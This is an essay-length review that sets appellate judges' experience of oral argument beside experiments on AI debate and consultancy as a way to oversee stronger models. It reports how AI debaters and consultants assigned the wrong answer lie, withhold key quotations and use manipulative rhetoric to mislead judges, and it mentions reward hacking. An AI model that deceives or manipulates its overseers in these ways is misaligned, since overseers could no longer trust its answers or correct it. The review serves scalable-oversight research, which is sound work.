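Most other estimates come from memory. For his 2002 article *Oral Argument*, Wolfson, an appellate judge in Illinois, surveyed 16 of the 24 judges in his district, which covers Chicago. He first asked in what percentage of argued cases the argument had affected their decision in any way, including by confirming a view they already held. The answers ranged from zero to 100%, and six judges said half or more.

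He then asked the judges in what percentage of those affected cases the argument had changed their mind about an issue. Ten of the 16 said 5% or less, and nobody said more than 20%. Because the second question covered only the affected cases, a judge who answered 50% to the first and 5% to the second was reporting a change of mind in only 2.5% of argued cases.

Wolfson estimated from his own experience that argument "changes or makes up minds" in 5 to 10% of cases, and admitted that this might be generous. His figure includes judges who arrive undecided, whom his second question left out. He still thought the hearings worthwhile, because judges don't know beforehand which cases argument will affect. He also valued finding out whether he was about to do "something stupid", since this can improve an opinion without changing who wins.

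*Wither Oral Argument?* (Martin and Freeman, 2018) reproduces a report by the American Academy of Appellate Lawyers in which federal appellate judges gave a higher range, 10 to 20% of argued cases. The academy campaigns for more hearings, and its members argue appeals for a living, so it had an interest in a high number. But its figures came from judges and are close to Arnold's tally.

All of these reports could overstate or understate the effect of oral argument. Judges may like to think of themselves as open to persuasion and remember the occasions when they were. They may also fail to notice a gradual change, or credit their own reflection for a point that an advocate made. Someone who counts only reversals of a settled view will also get a lower number than someone who counts every doubt that a hearing resolved.

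### Justice Blackmun's grades

Johnson and colleagues studied the effect of argument by using a justice's grades of the advocates rather than asking judges about their own thinking. Justice Harry Blackmun, who sat on the Supreme Court from 1970 to 1994, recorded the grades in notes he took during arguments. He used letters at first, then a scale of 1 to 100, and finally a scale of 1 to 8. Johnson and colleagues took a random sample of 539 cases, converted the grades to a common scale, and calculated how much higher or lower the appellant's lawyer scored than the opposing lawyer.

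Blackmun might have given higher grades to the side he already preferred. Johnson and colleagues therefore left out his votes and tested whether his grades predicted how the other justices voted. They controlled for each justice's ideology, the government's involvement and the lawyers' backgrounds.

In an average case, a justice had a 59.2% chance of voting to reverse the lower court. If the appellant's lawyer performed one standard deviation better, the chance rose to 65.0%. It was 81.4% when the appellant's lawyer outperformed the opponent by the widest margin in the sample, and 32.9% when the opponent had the widest advantage. Few hearings are that lopsided, so the rise of about six percentage points is a better guide to a normal case.

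The grades reflected substance as well as style. In a subset of 70 cases, 95% of the sentences in Blackmun's notes were about the substance of the arguments. Sometimes he noted how an argument had affected him, as in a 1981 labour case where he wrote that it had persuaded him to reverse. He gave that lawyer a 5 out of 8, about average.

Two further results are less encouraging for the idea that argument fills gaps in a judge's knowledge. Johnson and colleagues expected the lawyers' performance to matter more in complex cases, where justices should need more help, but found no such increase. Their measure of complexity, based on the number of legal issues and provisions in a case, was crude and may have missed what makes a case hard to understand. In their main model, the effect of the grades also almost vanished in cases that reached the front page of the *New York Times*. The justices probably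 already knew more about those cases and had firmer views on them.

The most serious problem is that a lawyer with a strong case will usually find it easier to argue well. The grades might then predict votes because both reflect the merits, even if the hearing changed nothing. Johnson and colleagues recognise this, and also that good oral advocates may have written better briefs. They reply that the Supreme Court takes difficult cases where neither side's position is clearly better, and that rough controls for one-sided cases did not alter their main result. But the justices were unanimous in about 40% of the cases that Epstein and colleagues studied, which casts doubt on the claim that the sides are usually so evenly matched.

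Even if good advocacy wins votes, it may not lead to better decisions. The lawyers with the most experience before the Supreme Court scored about seven points higher on Blackmun's 100-point scale than those with none. To the extent performance moves votes, it favours clients who can get an experienced lawyer, whether or not they are right.

### Which appeals get a hearing

Federal appellate courts must allow oral argument unless all three judges on the panel agree that it is unnecessary, for instance because earlier decisions settle the issue or the briefs are sufficient. In practice, they heard argument in 6,646 of the 55,216 appeals they closed in the year to September 2014, or 12%. These figures exclude the Federal Circuit, a specialised court.

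In its report, the academy calls 12% an unfair figure because it includes many appeals in which a hearing was never likely to help, such as those brought by people without lawyers. But even after the academy removed such cases, only two of the regional courts heard argument in more than half of the remainder. When academy members asked judges why they didn't hear argument more often, the judges cited their workload, the cost to the parties, and the belief that argument was unlikely to change the result.

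Courts differ widely in how often they hear oral argument. The Seventh Circuit, based in Chicago, hears it in nearly every case where both sides have lawyers, while the busier Eleventh Circuit, in the south-east, decided 92.3% of its cases on the briefs alone in 2016 (Venter 2017). *The Case Against Oral Argument*, Venter's paper, argues that the Seventh Circuit's practice may waste judges' time.

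Her main reason is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and interpret information in ways that fit what one already expects. A judge who leans against one side asks it hostile questions, hears the answers as confirmation, and becomes harder to persuade. Venter studied 100 Seventh Circuit arguments heard by at least one of three particular judges, one of whom was Posner. She and her assistants classified the questions as friendly, neutral or hostile, and compared them with the decisions. In about 10% of cases, the outcome differed from what the questioning had suggested.

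Venter infers that judges seldom change their minds at argument, but this follows only if their questions reveal the views they brought to the hearing. A judge might instead arrive undecided, hear a bad answer, turn hostile and vote accordingly. The questions would then match the vote even though the argument had decided it. Conversely, some of the surprising 10% may be cases in which the listeners misread the judges' tone. Venter's figures are compatible with confirmation bias, but they don't show that it occurred.

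Ten percent may also be enough to justify the hearings. If argument changed the outcome in a tenth of the appeals the courts heard in 2014, that would be more than 660 cases.

Venter proposes that judges send the parties written questions instead. Advocates would have time to find the right page of the record, and a judge would be less likely to mistake nerves for a weak case. But judges would lose the chance to follow up immediately, as Sotomayor did with her question about the catch log.

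### Why court data do not measure accuracy

When a judge changes a vote after argument, the new vote may be better or worse than the old one. Ruggero Aldisert, a federal appellate judge whom Wolfson quotes, said that when he changed his mind it was usually because the lawyer's performance "did not meet the promise of the brief". The new vote would be better if questioning had exposed a bad argument in the brief and worse if the lawyer had been too flustered to defend a sound one, but Aldisert would have recorded a change of mind in both cases.

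The rate at which judges change their minds in argued cases probably overstates how often a hearing would matter in other cases, because courts select the cases they hear. Wolfson's court decided the easy appeals without argument and scheduled hearings for those with interesting or troublesome legal issues, and the Supreme Court selects its cases even more strictly. But judges told the academy that they could not identify in advance the cases in which they would change their minds, so courts are probably denying hearings in some appeals where argument would have mattered.

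None of these studies randomly assigned appeals to be argued or decided on the briefs alone. Random assignment could show whether hearings change outcomes, but not whether they improve them without some independent way to tell which outcomes are correct. Researchers could measure something narrower, such as whether judges misstate the record less often after hearing argument, because anyone can check an opinion against the record.

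## Experiments in which the judge questions the debaters

Researchers can measure how often judges decide correctly by running debates on questions whose answers are already known. In the story debates of Michael and colleagues, judges were right 84% of the time. All of them could question the debaters at every turn, so the figure doesn't show how much the questions contributed. In a later experiment, accuracy was the same with and without a questioning judge.

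### How the story debates worked

Michael and colleagues took their questions from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice reading tests on long texts. The stories they used were science fiction and averaged about 28,000 characters. They kept only questions that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story and that every reader got right with unlimited time. They also left out questions that could be answered from a sentence or two of the story. Judges had almost no basis for choosing an answer at the start, and in 91% of debates the judge's first estimate was within five points of 50%.

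The nineteen participants were twelve undergraduates from New York University's debate team, six members of the research team, and a master's student with six years' experience of studying Jewish legal argument. On each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation. The judge had the same 750-character limit and could ask a question, explain their reading of the story so far, or name something that one side had to prove.

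Each extra round cost the judges a little. Their score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Suppose a judge continues twice and ends 90% sure of the right answer. The logarithm of 0.9 to base 2 is about −0.15 and the penalty is 0.10, so the score is −0.25. If the judge had been 90% sure of the wrong answer, p would be 0.1 and the score about −3.42. A judge who reports 50% at the start and stops at once gets −1. Confident mistakes cost so much that judges do best, on average, by reporting what they really believe.

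Because of the penalty, another round of questions is worthwhile for a judge who is 90% sure only if it can be expected to raise that confidence by at least about two percentage points. Each debater's score was the logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to that debater's answer. Michael and colleagues didn't penalize debaters for length because they didn't want to give a losing debater a reason to end the debate early.

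### Accuracy with and without an opponent

In consultancy, the judge had the same powers but faced a single expert, who could write twice as much per turn to keep the amount of text comparable. Michael and colleagues ran both procedures using only human judges, with either people or GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, as the experts.

| Setting | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average judge score |
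|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| AI debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

Judges were ten percentage points more accurate with human debate than with human consultancy, and debate took fewer rounds. Michael and colleagues estimate that even a perfect judge would have reached only about 92.5% accuracy, because some of the questions being debated were faulty. But in every setting except human debate, the average judge would have scored higher by declaring 50% confidence at the start and asking nothing.

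The ten-point gap is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04, or 0.0487 after adjusting for differences between judges). The team added consultancy about four months into the seven-month study, so the mix of judges and experts differed between the two conditions. Given later results, I would be surprised if the gap were pure chance, but its size is uncertain.

GPT-4 was a poor debater by comparison. It quoted less than half as much of the story as the human debaters, and about a third of what it quoted in debates was repetition. Judges complained that asking it for new quotations did not reliably work. When the AI consultant defended the wrong answer, judges were right 87% of the time, compared with 60% when a human consultant did so. They were right only 74% of the time when the AI defended the right answer. Questioning seems to have worked well against a clumsy liar, since judges found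 that GPT-4's replies about the other answer often revealed that it was lying.

In 52% of the mistaken consultancies (about 13 of 25), the judge failed to draw key evidence out of a dishonest expert. Mistaken debates had other causes. In 46% of them, the honest debater failed to use important evidence, and in 38%, the judge overlooked a clear argument the honest debater had made.

The participants met regularly to discuss what had gone wrong, and the judges worked out some tactics for consultancy. Asking for evidence for the other answer often failed, because a dishonest consultant could reply that the story contained none. A better tactic was to describe a version of events in which the other answer was right and ask for quotations that disproved it. Judges also learned to ask for the text surrounding a quotation, or for a passage from a part of the story that the consultant had avoided.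 They warned one another not to trust a consultant merely for being responsive.

### The planted invoice

A question about the spy story *The Cool War* illustrates what a judge's questions can do. Michael and colleagues picked it out as an interesting case, so it may not be typical. The question was why Pashkov, a Russian agent, sold small arms to some Cubans. The right answer was that he wanted to use the Cubans as a scapegoat for his own plans, and the wrong one was that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans.

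The honest debater opened with a report of the arrest of two Cuban agents, who claimed that "a fat little Russian" had framed them. The dishonest debater quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The judge moved to 70% confidence in the wrong answer, partly from mistakenly believing that the honest debater hadn't mentioned arms. The judge then asked the honest debater whether the fat little Russian was Pashkov and why an ambulance mattered to the plot, and told the dishonest debater to quote the whole conversation with the Cubans.

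The honest debater pointed out the judge's mistake, explained the ambulance, and identified Pashkov from a line about the size of his hospital gown. The judge apologised and moved to 60% for the right answer. The judge also said that the honest debater would win by showing that the sale was part of an attempt to frame the Cubans.

Two quotations met it. In one, Pashkov has taken an invoice from the Cubans and drops it on the front seat of a stolen car. In the other, an official describes the discovery of the car and the invoice, which is for six cases of ammunition. The dishonest debater, still trying to supply the full conversation, quoted the moment when Pashkov slips the invoice into his pocket. The judge ended up giving the right answer a 99% probability, noting that the dishonest debater had not contested any of the other side's evidence.

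In a consultancy on the same question, the consultant defended the wrong answer for eleven turns. The judge asked what a dishonest debater would cite for the other answer, requested the first and last 500 characters of the story, and pressed for evidence of Pashkov's real intentions. The consultant answered cooperatively, and even quoted the line about the invoice going into his pocket, but never revealed where the invoice ended up. The judge suspected that the consultant was hiding something but chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence.

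The judge in the consultancy asked more questions, some of them good, but had nobody who both knew about the stolen car and wanted to mention it. In the debate, the judge's questions cleared up a misreading, and the honest debater learned from them which link was missing. But the honest debater had read the whole story and might have quoted the planted invoice in the next speech without any prompting.

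A persistent judge can sometimes defeat a lone expert. In another consultancy, the expert claimed that the main benefit of becoming a "changeling", a person altered to live on a harsh planet, was superhuman powers. The judge noticed that the expert's quotations broke off at convenient places and kept demanding the missing words by their position in the text. The missing words showed that hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling, and that a law let convicts shorten their sentences by doing so. After nine speeches, the judge chose the right answer with 90% confidence. Michael and colleagues call this success atypical.

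### Why questions seemed to matter

Before choosing their protocol, Michael and colleagues tried debates in which the judge stayed silent and the debaters took turns until both agreed to stop. Debaters couldn't tell whether they had satisfied the judge on a point, so they argued it again. Judges had basic confusions that nobody cleared up. Honest debaters often stopped too soon because they overestimated how convincing their case was to someone who hadn't read the story.

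This account of what a judge's questions are for is plausible, but it comes from informal trials with no reported accuracy figures. The silent judges could also no longer decide when the debate ended, which may have caused some of the trouble.

Another reason to credit the questions was that two earlier experiments with QuALITY stories, in which the judge could not ask any, had found no benefit from debate. For the first, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid writers to argue for a right or a wrong answer in up to 500 characters, with one to three short excerpts from the story. They then gave 194 online workers 90 seconds to look at the story and choose an answer. The workers did best when they saw the excerpts without the arguments, and worst when they saw neither.

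The writers in that study had not replied to each other, so Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added replies in the next experiment, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They used 16 judges, the better half of a group of 32, and gave them up to five minutes per judgement. Judges who saw only the story and the excerpts were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5% of the time, and abstained on the rest. Those who also read the arguments and replies were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. The difference was not statistically significant, and a stronger incentive to abstain when unsure made the error rates almost equal.

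Michael and colleagues suggest three reasons why their own debates went better. Their debaters always faced the possibility of another round, their judges could ask questions, and their judges could not look at the story. The last reason may matter a great deal, because a judge who can skim the story needs the debaters less. Because the debates differed in all three ways at once, the comparison can't show that the questions caused any of the improvement.

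### The same debates without questions

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested the effect of the judge's questions more directly. Their debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. The model wrote 16 candidates for each speech, and a second model selected the one most likely to persuade a judge. Every debate lasted three rounds, with at most 150 words per speech. Human judges either read the finished transcript (static debate) or could comment or ask a question after the first and second rounds (interactive debate).

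Khan and colleagues recruited 30 judges and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with one another and how well they explained their decisions. The main test used 47 questions and produced 953 judgements across the two kinds of debate and two kinds of consultancy. Judges got no feedback on their answers after their initial training.

Human judges were right in 88% of debates, and Khan and colleagues report identical accuracy for the static and interactive versions. This surprised them, because they had expected judges to use their questions to steer the debate towards whatever they were unsure about. Judges in consultancy were right 78% of the time, and people who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. Judges were more accurate in each kind of debate than in the matching kind of consultancy.

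Khan and colleagues ran interactive debates on 400 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo questioning the debaters, and every model that judged them was less accurate than in debates without questioning. But most of these models read answers to GPT-4-Turbo's questions instead of asking their own.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared debate and consultancy on nine tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic, with AI models in every role. They left out interactive debate because Khan and colleagues had found no improvement from it. Their judges could therefore question a consultant but not the debaters. The judges were still more accurate in debate, which suggests that an opponent helps a judge more than the ability to ask questions does.

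The static debates also weaken the case that questions explain why Michael and colleagues succeeded where the earlier studies had failed. Judges in static debates asked nothing and still did far better than people who were given only the question under debate. The judges in the earlier studies had access to the story, which is a more likely explanation for the difference.

The "identical" result does not rule out a real difference, however. The 953 judgements were split across four conditions, so each kind of debate had roughly 240. At an accuracy of 88%, a sample of that size could easily miss a true difference of five percentage points. Judges were wrong in only 12% of debates, so an improvement of five points would remove about two-fifths of their errors.

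Combining several judges' verdicts had a clearer effect. When Khan and colleagues pooled up to six judgements on the same question and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy in debate rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. On these questions, a panel of silent judges would probably have been a better use of resources than one judge who asked questions.

### Verified quotations in place of a record

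In the story experiments, verified quotations partly serve the purpose that the record serves in an appeal. Khan and colleagues used software that compared each quotation with the story, ignoring capitals and punctuation, and labelled it verified or unverified. They told judges to trust only the verified ones. Without this check, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was true.

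Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 13 said they relied mostly on these quotations. Khan and colleagues also removed either the quotations or the arguments from debates with an AI judge. Accuracy fell without the quotations and was highest without the arguments, because arguments gave the dishonest debater more opportunity to mislead. Parrish and colleagues had similarly found that excerpts improved people's accuracy but arguments did not.

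A verified quotation can still be selective, as can an advocate's page reference. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, human consultants quoted more per round than human debaters did, but the consultants' judges were wrong more often. The debaters revealed only 3.5% of a story on average. A debate judge who suspects that a quotation is misleading has to ask for the missing lines, and the debater who answers may be the one who left them out.

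Many debate topics also have no agreed text to quote from. Khan and colleagues expect debates about physics to need experimental data and debates about mathematics to need access to simulators. The judge would then have to ask for evidence other than quotations, which an honest debater might find harder to supply on demand.

### Why the questions may have added nothing

One possible explanation is that the opponent already raises the doubts a judge would have. The errors in consultancy fit this explanation well. Khan and colleagues found that in 74% of mistaken consultancies the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest expert, an even larger share than in the earlier study. In a debate, the honest side has a strong incentive to volunteer that evidence. Extra rounds, each with another question from an AI judge, also improved accuracy in consultancy but not in debate.

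That last result may partly reflect how readily the AI judge agreed with consultants. Michael points out in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that it did so about 90% of the time in this experiment. At that rate, almost anything that made it more sceptical would have helped.

It is also hard to credit the opponent's replies. When Kenton and colleagues cut debates from three rounds to one, so that neither side could answer the other, accuracy did not change significantly. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, AI judges did best after one or two rounds. For these judges, most of the benefit seems to have come from seeing a case for each answer side by side. If they learned little from the later exchanges, questions meant to steer those exchanges could not add much.

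Another explanation is that the judges asked poor questions. This is hard to test because Khan and colleagues don't report an assessment of the questions. Their judges had less chance to improve than those of Michael and colleagues, who learned the right answer after every debate and discussed their mistakes together. Khan and colleagues' judges could also speak only twice, so a judge who got an evasive answer after the first round could press the point once more before having to decide. In the *Yates* argument, Kennedy needed several questions in quick succession to establish what Badalamenti thought about a photograph.

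The debaters' answers may have been a bigger problem than the questions. In 67% of the debates that judges decided wrongly, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations, often missing one that would have settled the matter. Asking for better evidence achieves little if the debater can't find it. The honest debater failed to address a judge's question in only 5% of the wrongly decided debates. The share among interactive debates was probably about twice as high, because the 5% figure also covers static debates, in which judges asked no questions.

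GPT-4-Turbo dates from 2023 and is much weaker than the models of 2026. A stronger honest debater would be better at finding the passage a judge asks for, which could make questions more useful. But it might also quote that passage without being asked, and a stronger dishonest debater would be better at giving answers that sound complete. The 2024 result doesn't show which effect would be largest.

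Both experiments with questioning judges also tested only a gap in information between judge and debaters. Kenton and colleagues tested judges that were less capable than the debaters. On tasks with no hidden text, they found little or no advantage for debate over letting the judge answer alone, but the judges in those debates did not ask questions. A weak judge might gain more than a strong one from asking for an explanation of a difficult step, or might not know which step to ask about.

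Questions could also work by deterrence, since an advocate who expects hard questions has a reason to drop claims that won't survive them. In AI debate, this effect would appear during training, as debaters lost whenever they could not defend what they had said. Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues instructed their models to debate but did not train them on the judges' verdicts, so the models could not learn from losing to drop claims they couldn't defend.

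A better test would randomly assign judges to ask questions or stay silent, while keeping the debaters, the length of the debate and the rule for ending it the same. A third group of judges could read transcripts of the questioned debates. If they did as well as the judges who asked the questions, the benefit would come from the evidence the questions brought out. If only the questioners did better than the silent judges, the benefit would come from having their own doubts answered. Running the test before and after training the debaters would show whether the prospect of questions makes them more honest.

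## How weak or biased judges handle debate

A judge of advanced AI systems may reason less well than the debaters, hold a false belief before the debate starts, or respond to how an argument sounds. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 examined judges with these weaknesses, but the judges could question the debaters in only one.

### A weaker model as judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) paired strong models with weaker judges on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. One model, the proposer, wrote a solution and argued for it. Another, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. The judge saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decided whether the solution was correct. The judge could not ask questions, because letting it do so had no significant effect on accuracy in preliminary runs with one model. In the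 consultancy condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. It never had to defend an answer it thought was wrong, whereas consultants in the story experiments had to half the time.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which penalises a judge for approving everything. For each type of verdict, "correct" and "incorrect", they calculated

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of those verdicts that were right and R is the share of such solutions that the judge identified. Macro-F1 is the average of the two results. Suppose 70% of the solutions are correct and the judge approves them all. Its accuracy is 70%, but its F1 is 0.82 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 0.41.

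Adding a critic raised macro-F1 by 0.14 to 0.16 in three of the five pairings of debaters and judge, and made no detectable difference in the other two. In those three, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions. In training, approving a wrong solution is a more important error to prevent than rejecting a correct one, because it rewards the model for producing the wrong solution.

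The size of the benefit depended heavily on the judge. Elasky and colleagues had different judges read the same transcripts of programming debates by one model, Qwen3.5-122B, which has 122 billion parameters.

| Judge | Instructions to judge | Consultancy | Debate | Advantage of debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 0.692 | 0.833 | 0.140 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 0.073 |
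| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 0.805 | 0.837 | 0.033 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | 0.019 |

The debate scores hardly moved. Debate's advantage shrank because judges did better in consultancy, and in the last row that advantage is no longer statistically significant. The larger judge is the same model as the debaters, so it could find most of the critic's objections itself.

The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence, work through an example and reject the program only after finding a specific input on which it failed. Elasky and colleagues looked at solutions that both debaters endorsed and the smaller judge accepted after the opening statements but rejected after a full debate. Under these instructions, the judge had tended to invent counterexamples, often with arithmetic mistakes, and to trust them over both debaters. A judge in this position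 might do better to ask the debaters about its counterexample, since either of them could point out the mistake.

The weakest judge in the study, Qwen3-4B, gained nothing from debate, although the table might give the impression that the weakest judges gain most. Elasky and colleagues suggest that debate helps only if the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says. Both conditions failed in the two unsuccessful pairings. In one of them, the judge did its own checking in 67–82% of the sampled correct verdicts when there was no critic, but in only 16–31% when there was one. With a critic, it mostly summarised the objection instead of testing it. Because the study had only five pairings and both conditions failed together, it cannot show which matters more.

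In the successful pairings, verdicts after the critic's opening statement matched those after the full debate 94–99% of the time, so rebuttals added almost nothing. However, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that extra turns helped a weakened judge during training. Questions from the judge might help with a different problem, which is that nobody is left to object when a critic wrongly agrees with the proposer. Most of the critics' errors were of this kind. In a pilot on mathematics problems, a proposer gave 300 as the answer to a puzzle about sharing sweets among 25 students. The critic called the derivation logically sound, but the official answer was different, and only the judge could have asked the proposer to justify its reading of the puzzle.

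### People who start with the wrong belief

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues' *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used 68 judges in the United States, half of whom accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and half of whom were sceptical of it. Each judged several claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. In debate, one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued that the claim was true and another argued that it was false, both supplied with reference sources. The judge could question either debater in each of three rounds. In consultancy, the judge could question a single GPT-4o consultant with an assigned answer.

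Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies. Judges with mainstream views ended at 71% after debate and 56% after consultancy. Sceptics were also more accurate after debate, at 69% compared with 64%, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

Being able to ask questions gave judges little protection from a lone consultant. In 140 sessions, the judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. The judge still had the right answer at the end of only 49% of these sessions. But every judge in the study could ask questions, so the study cannot show how much the questions contributed in either setting.

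In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose topics on which most people have weaker opinions, such as supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion. Participants first chose between a true and a false general statement. They then chose between two more specific statements, designed so that someone with the false general belief would find the false one more attractive. For example, someone who thinks that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably doubt that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 then debated the specific statements for three rounds, and the participant chose again. Judges only read the debates, but those in the consultancy condition could question the consultant.

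The study analysed decisions by 507 people, but its main result comes from the 92 who each judged one debate alone. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Because they began below 50%, they would have improved on average even by guessing again. But 19 of the 54 who started with the wrong statement switched to the right one, while only 4 of the 38 who started with the right one switched away, a difference that random guessing would not produce.

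Among the 80 people in consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8% while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, even though they had asked questions. The final nine-point gap between debate and consultancy is weak evidence because the groups were small and started out so differently.

Debate also left many false beliefs in place. Among judges whose general belief was false, accuracy on the specific statement rose from 20% to 44%, which is still worse than chance.

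Taking a majority vote among judges helped more than having them discuss the debate. When Carro and colleagues grouped the human judges in threes and took a majority vote, the groups' accuracy rose from 43% before the debate to 63% after it. In a separate condition, judges read the debate and then discussed it in a chat room, which made them more confident but no more accurate. Unlike an appellate panel, they did not have to defend their verdicts in writing.

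### Models that start with the wrong belief

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to AI judges. When the judges had no instructions about what to believe, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance, and Google's small Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. The other larger models did not change significantly. Most of these judges probably knew the facts from their training data, so they could learn little from the debates but could still be misled.

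To imitate people with prior beliefs, the researchers instructed the models to hold either the true or the false general view. Claude Sonnet 4 judges with the false view were right 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20%. The researchers told each judge to answer from its assigned view, but to revise that view if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that kept its answer may therefore have been following the first instruction.

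Adding more AI judges did not reliably improve verdicts. Panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were no more accurate than panels of three, and requiring three copies to reach a consensus reduced their accuracy from 49% to 44%. Seven judges drawn from different models and given different personal backgrounds improved from 58% to 64% by deliberating. It is unclear whether the models or the backgrounds caused the improvement. A panel of identical models lacks much of the protection that a panel of appellate judges provides, because its members tend to make the same mistakes.

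### Rhetoric and speaking order

In Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues' *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), 369 people each judged one debate about a detective story. One AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each debater described the events, made its case and gave a rebuttal, in which it could not introduce new evidence. The judges had not read the story and could not ask questions.

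In most of the debates, Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a known weakness in human judgment. They made the arguments longer, filled them with jargon, added logical fallacies, or presented them so that an early point would dominate. Both sides had equal access to the facts, and neither could invent any. The rewriting moved verdicts towards the manipulated side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2. The estimated effect of each technique was between 7 and 11 points, but none was statistically significant on its own.

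The average probably overstates the effect of ordinary rhetoric, because Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the manipulated side and moved none away. But a debater trained to win would go through a similar selection.

People who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But they answered the bias question after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. Among those who explained their verdicts, people who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others, though some stories may have had clearer physical evidence. If the difference is real, it is a reason to let judges ask each side what physical evidence supports its accusation.

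Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. Each of the four stories had a fixed speaking order, so this compares two stories with two others, and the gap may reflect a difference in difficulty rather than an effect of order.

Carro and colleagues provide better evidence, because they presented every debate in both orders. Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B was right 83% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42% when it came second. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant order effect. A judge can easily test for this bias by reading a finished debate in both orders, but not if the debaters are answering its questions live, because the order then affects what they say.

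### Why the results differ

The four studies asked different things of their judges and compared debate with different alternatives.

| Study | Task | Judges | Questions to debaters? | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elasky and colleagues | Check a program or puzzle solution | Models | No | Consultancy with a freely chosen answer |
| Rahman and colleagues | Assess contested claims about COVID-19 | People and models | Yes, for the human judges | Consultancy with an assigned answer |
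| Carro and colleagues | Choose between statements about technology | People and models | No | The same judge before the debate |
| Liu and colleagues | Identify a culprit | People | No | The same debate without manipulation |

Human judges improved by 16 points in Carro and colleagues' debates, where they did not ask questions, and by 7 points in Rahman and colleagues' debates, where they could. This does not show that questions did harm, because Carro and colleagues' judges started 22 points lower and so had more room to improve. They also had weaker opinions to overcome and heard from a much newer model.

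The results for AI judges seem harder to reconcile. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o judges the beliefs and backgrounds of their human participants, and these judges reached 78.5% accuracy after debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona. Carro and colleagues also assigned beliefs to their judges, but most ended between 50% and 61%. However, a general opinion about COVID-19 does not imply that a particular claim about masks is true or false, whereas Carro and colleagues designed each general belief to favour one of the two specific answers. Half their judges therefore started with instructions that favoured the wrong answer.

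Elasky and colleagues' judges had no such instructions. They could check a critic's objection by working through the program, whereas a judge reading about American aviation policy in the 1970s has to rely on memory or on the debaters. This may be why debate helped several AI judges with code and puzzles but few with factual questions. Debate can also beat consultancy without improving on what the judge already believed, so the choice of baseline matters.

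Liu and colleagues' result is compatible with all of this. They show that rhetoric can bias a debate, but they did not test consultancy, in which a lone expert using the same techniques might bias a judge even more.

Together, the studies suggest that debate helps most when a debater can tell the judge something new that the judge can check. A strong prior belief reduces the benefit, and a very weak judge may get none. Questions could in principle help such a judge check what it has heard, by breaking an objection into steps small enough to follow. But none of the four studies reports a full comparison of the same judges with and without questions, and the preliminary runs by Elasky and colleagues give some reason to doubt that questions help.

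### Whether a model can ask useful questions

The closest test of whether AI judges can question debaters well comes from legal training. Lawyers prepare for appeals in practice hearings called moot courts, and those with money sometimes hire former judges to question them. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could ask the questions instead, by imitating individual US Supreme Court justices. The study used transcripts from 62 cases argued in 2024. Each system received the facts, the legal question, the argument so far and the name of the justice who spoke next, and had to write that justice's next remark. Some systems used only a prompt, while others could also search the case files and look up the justice's voting record.

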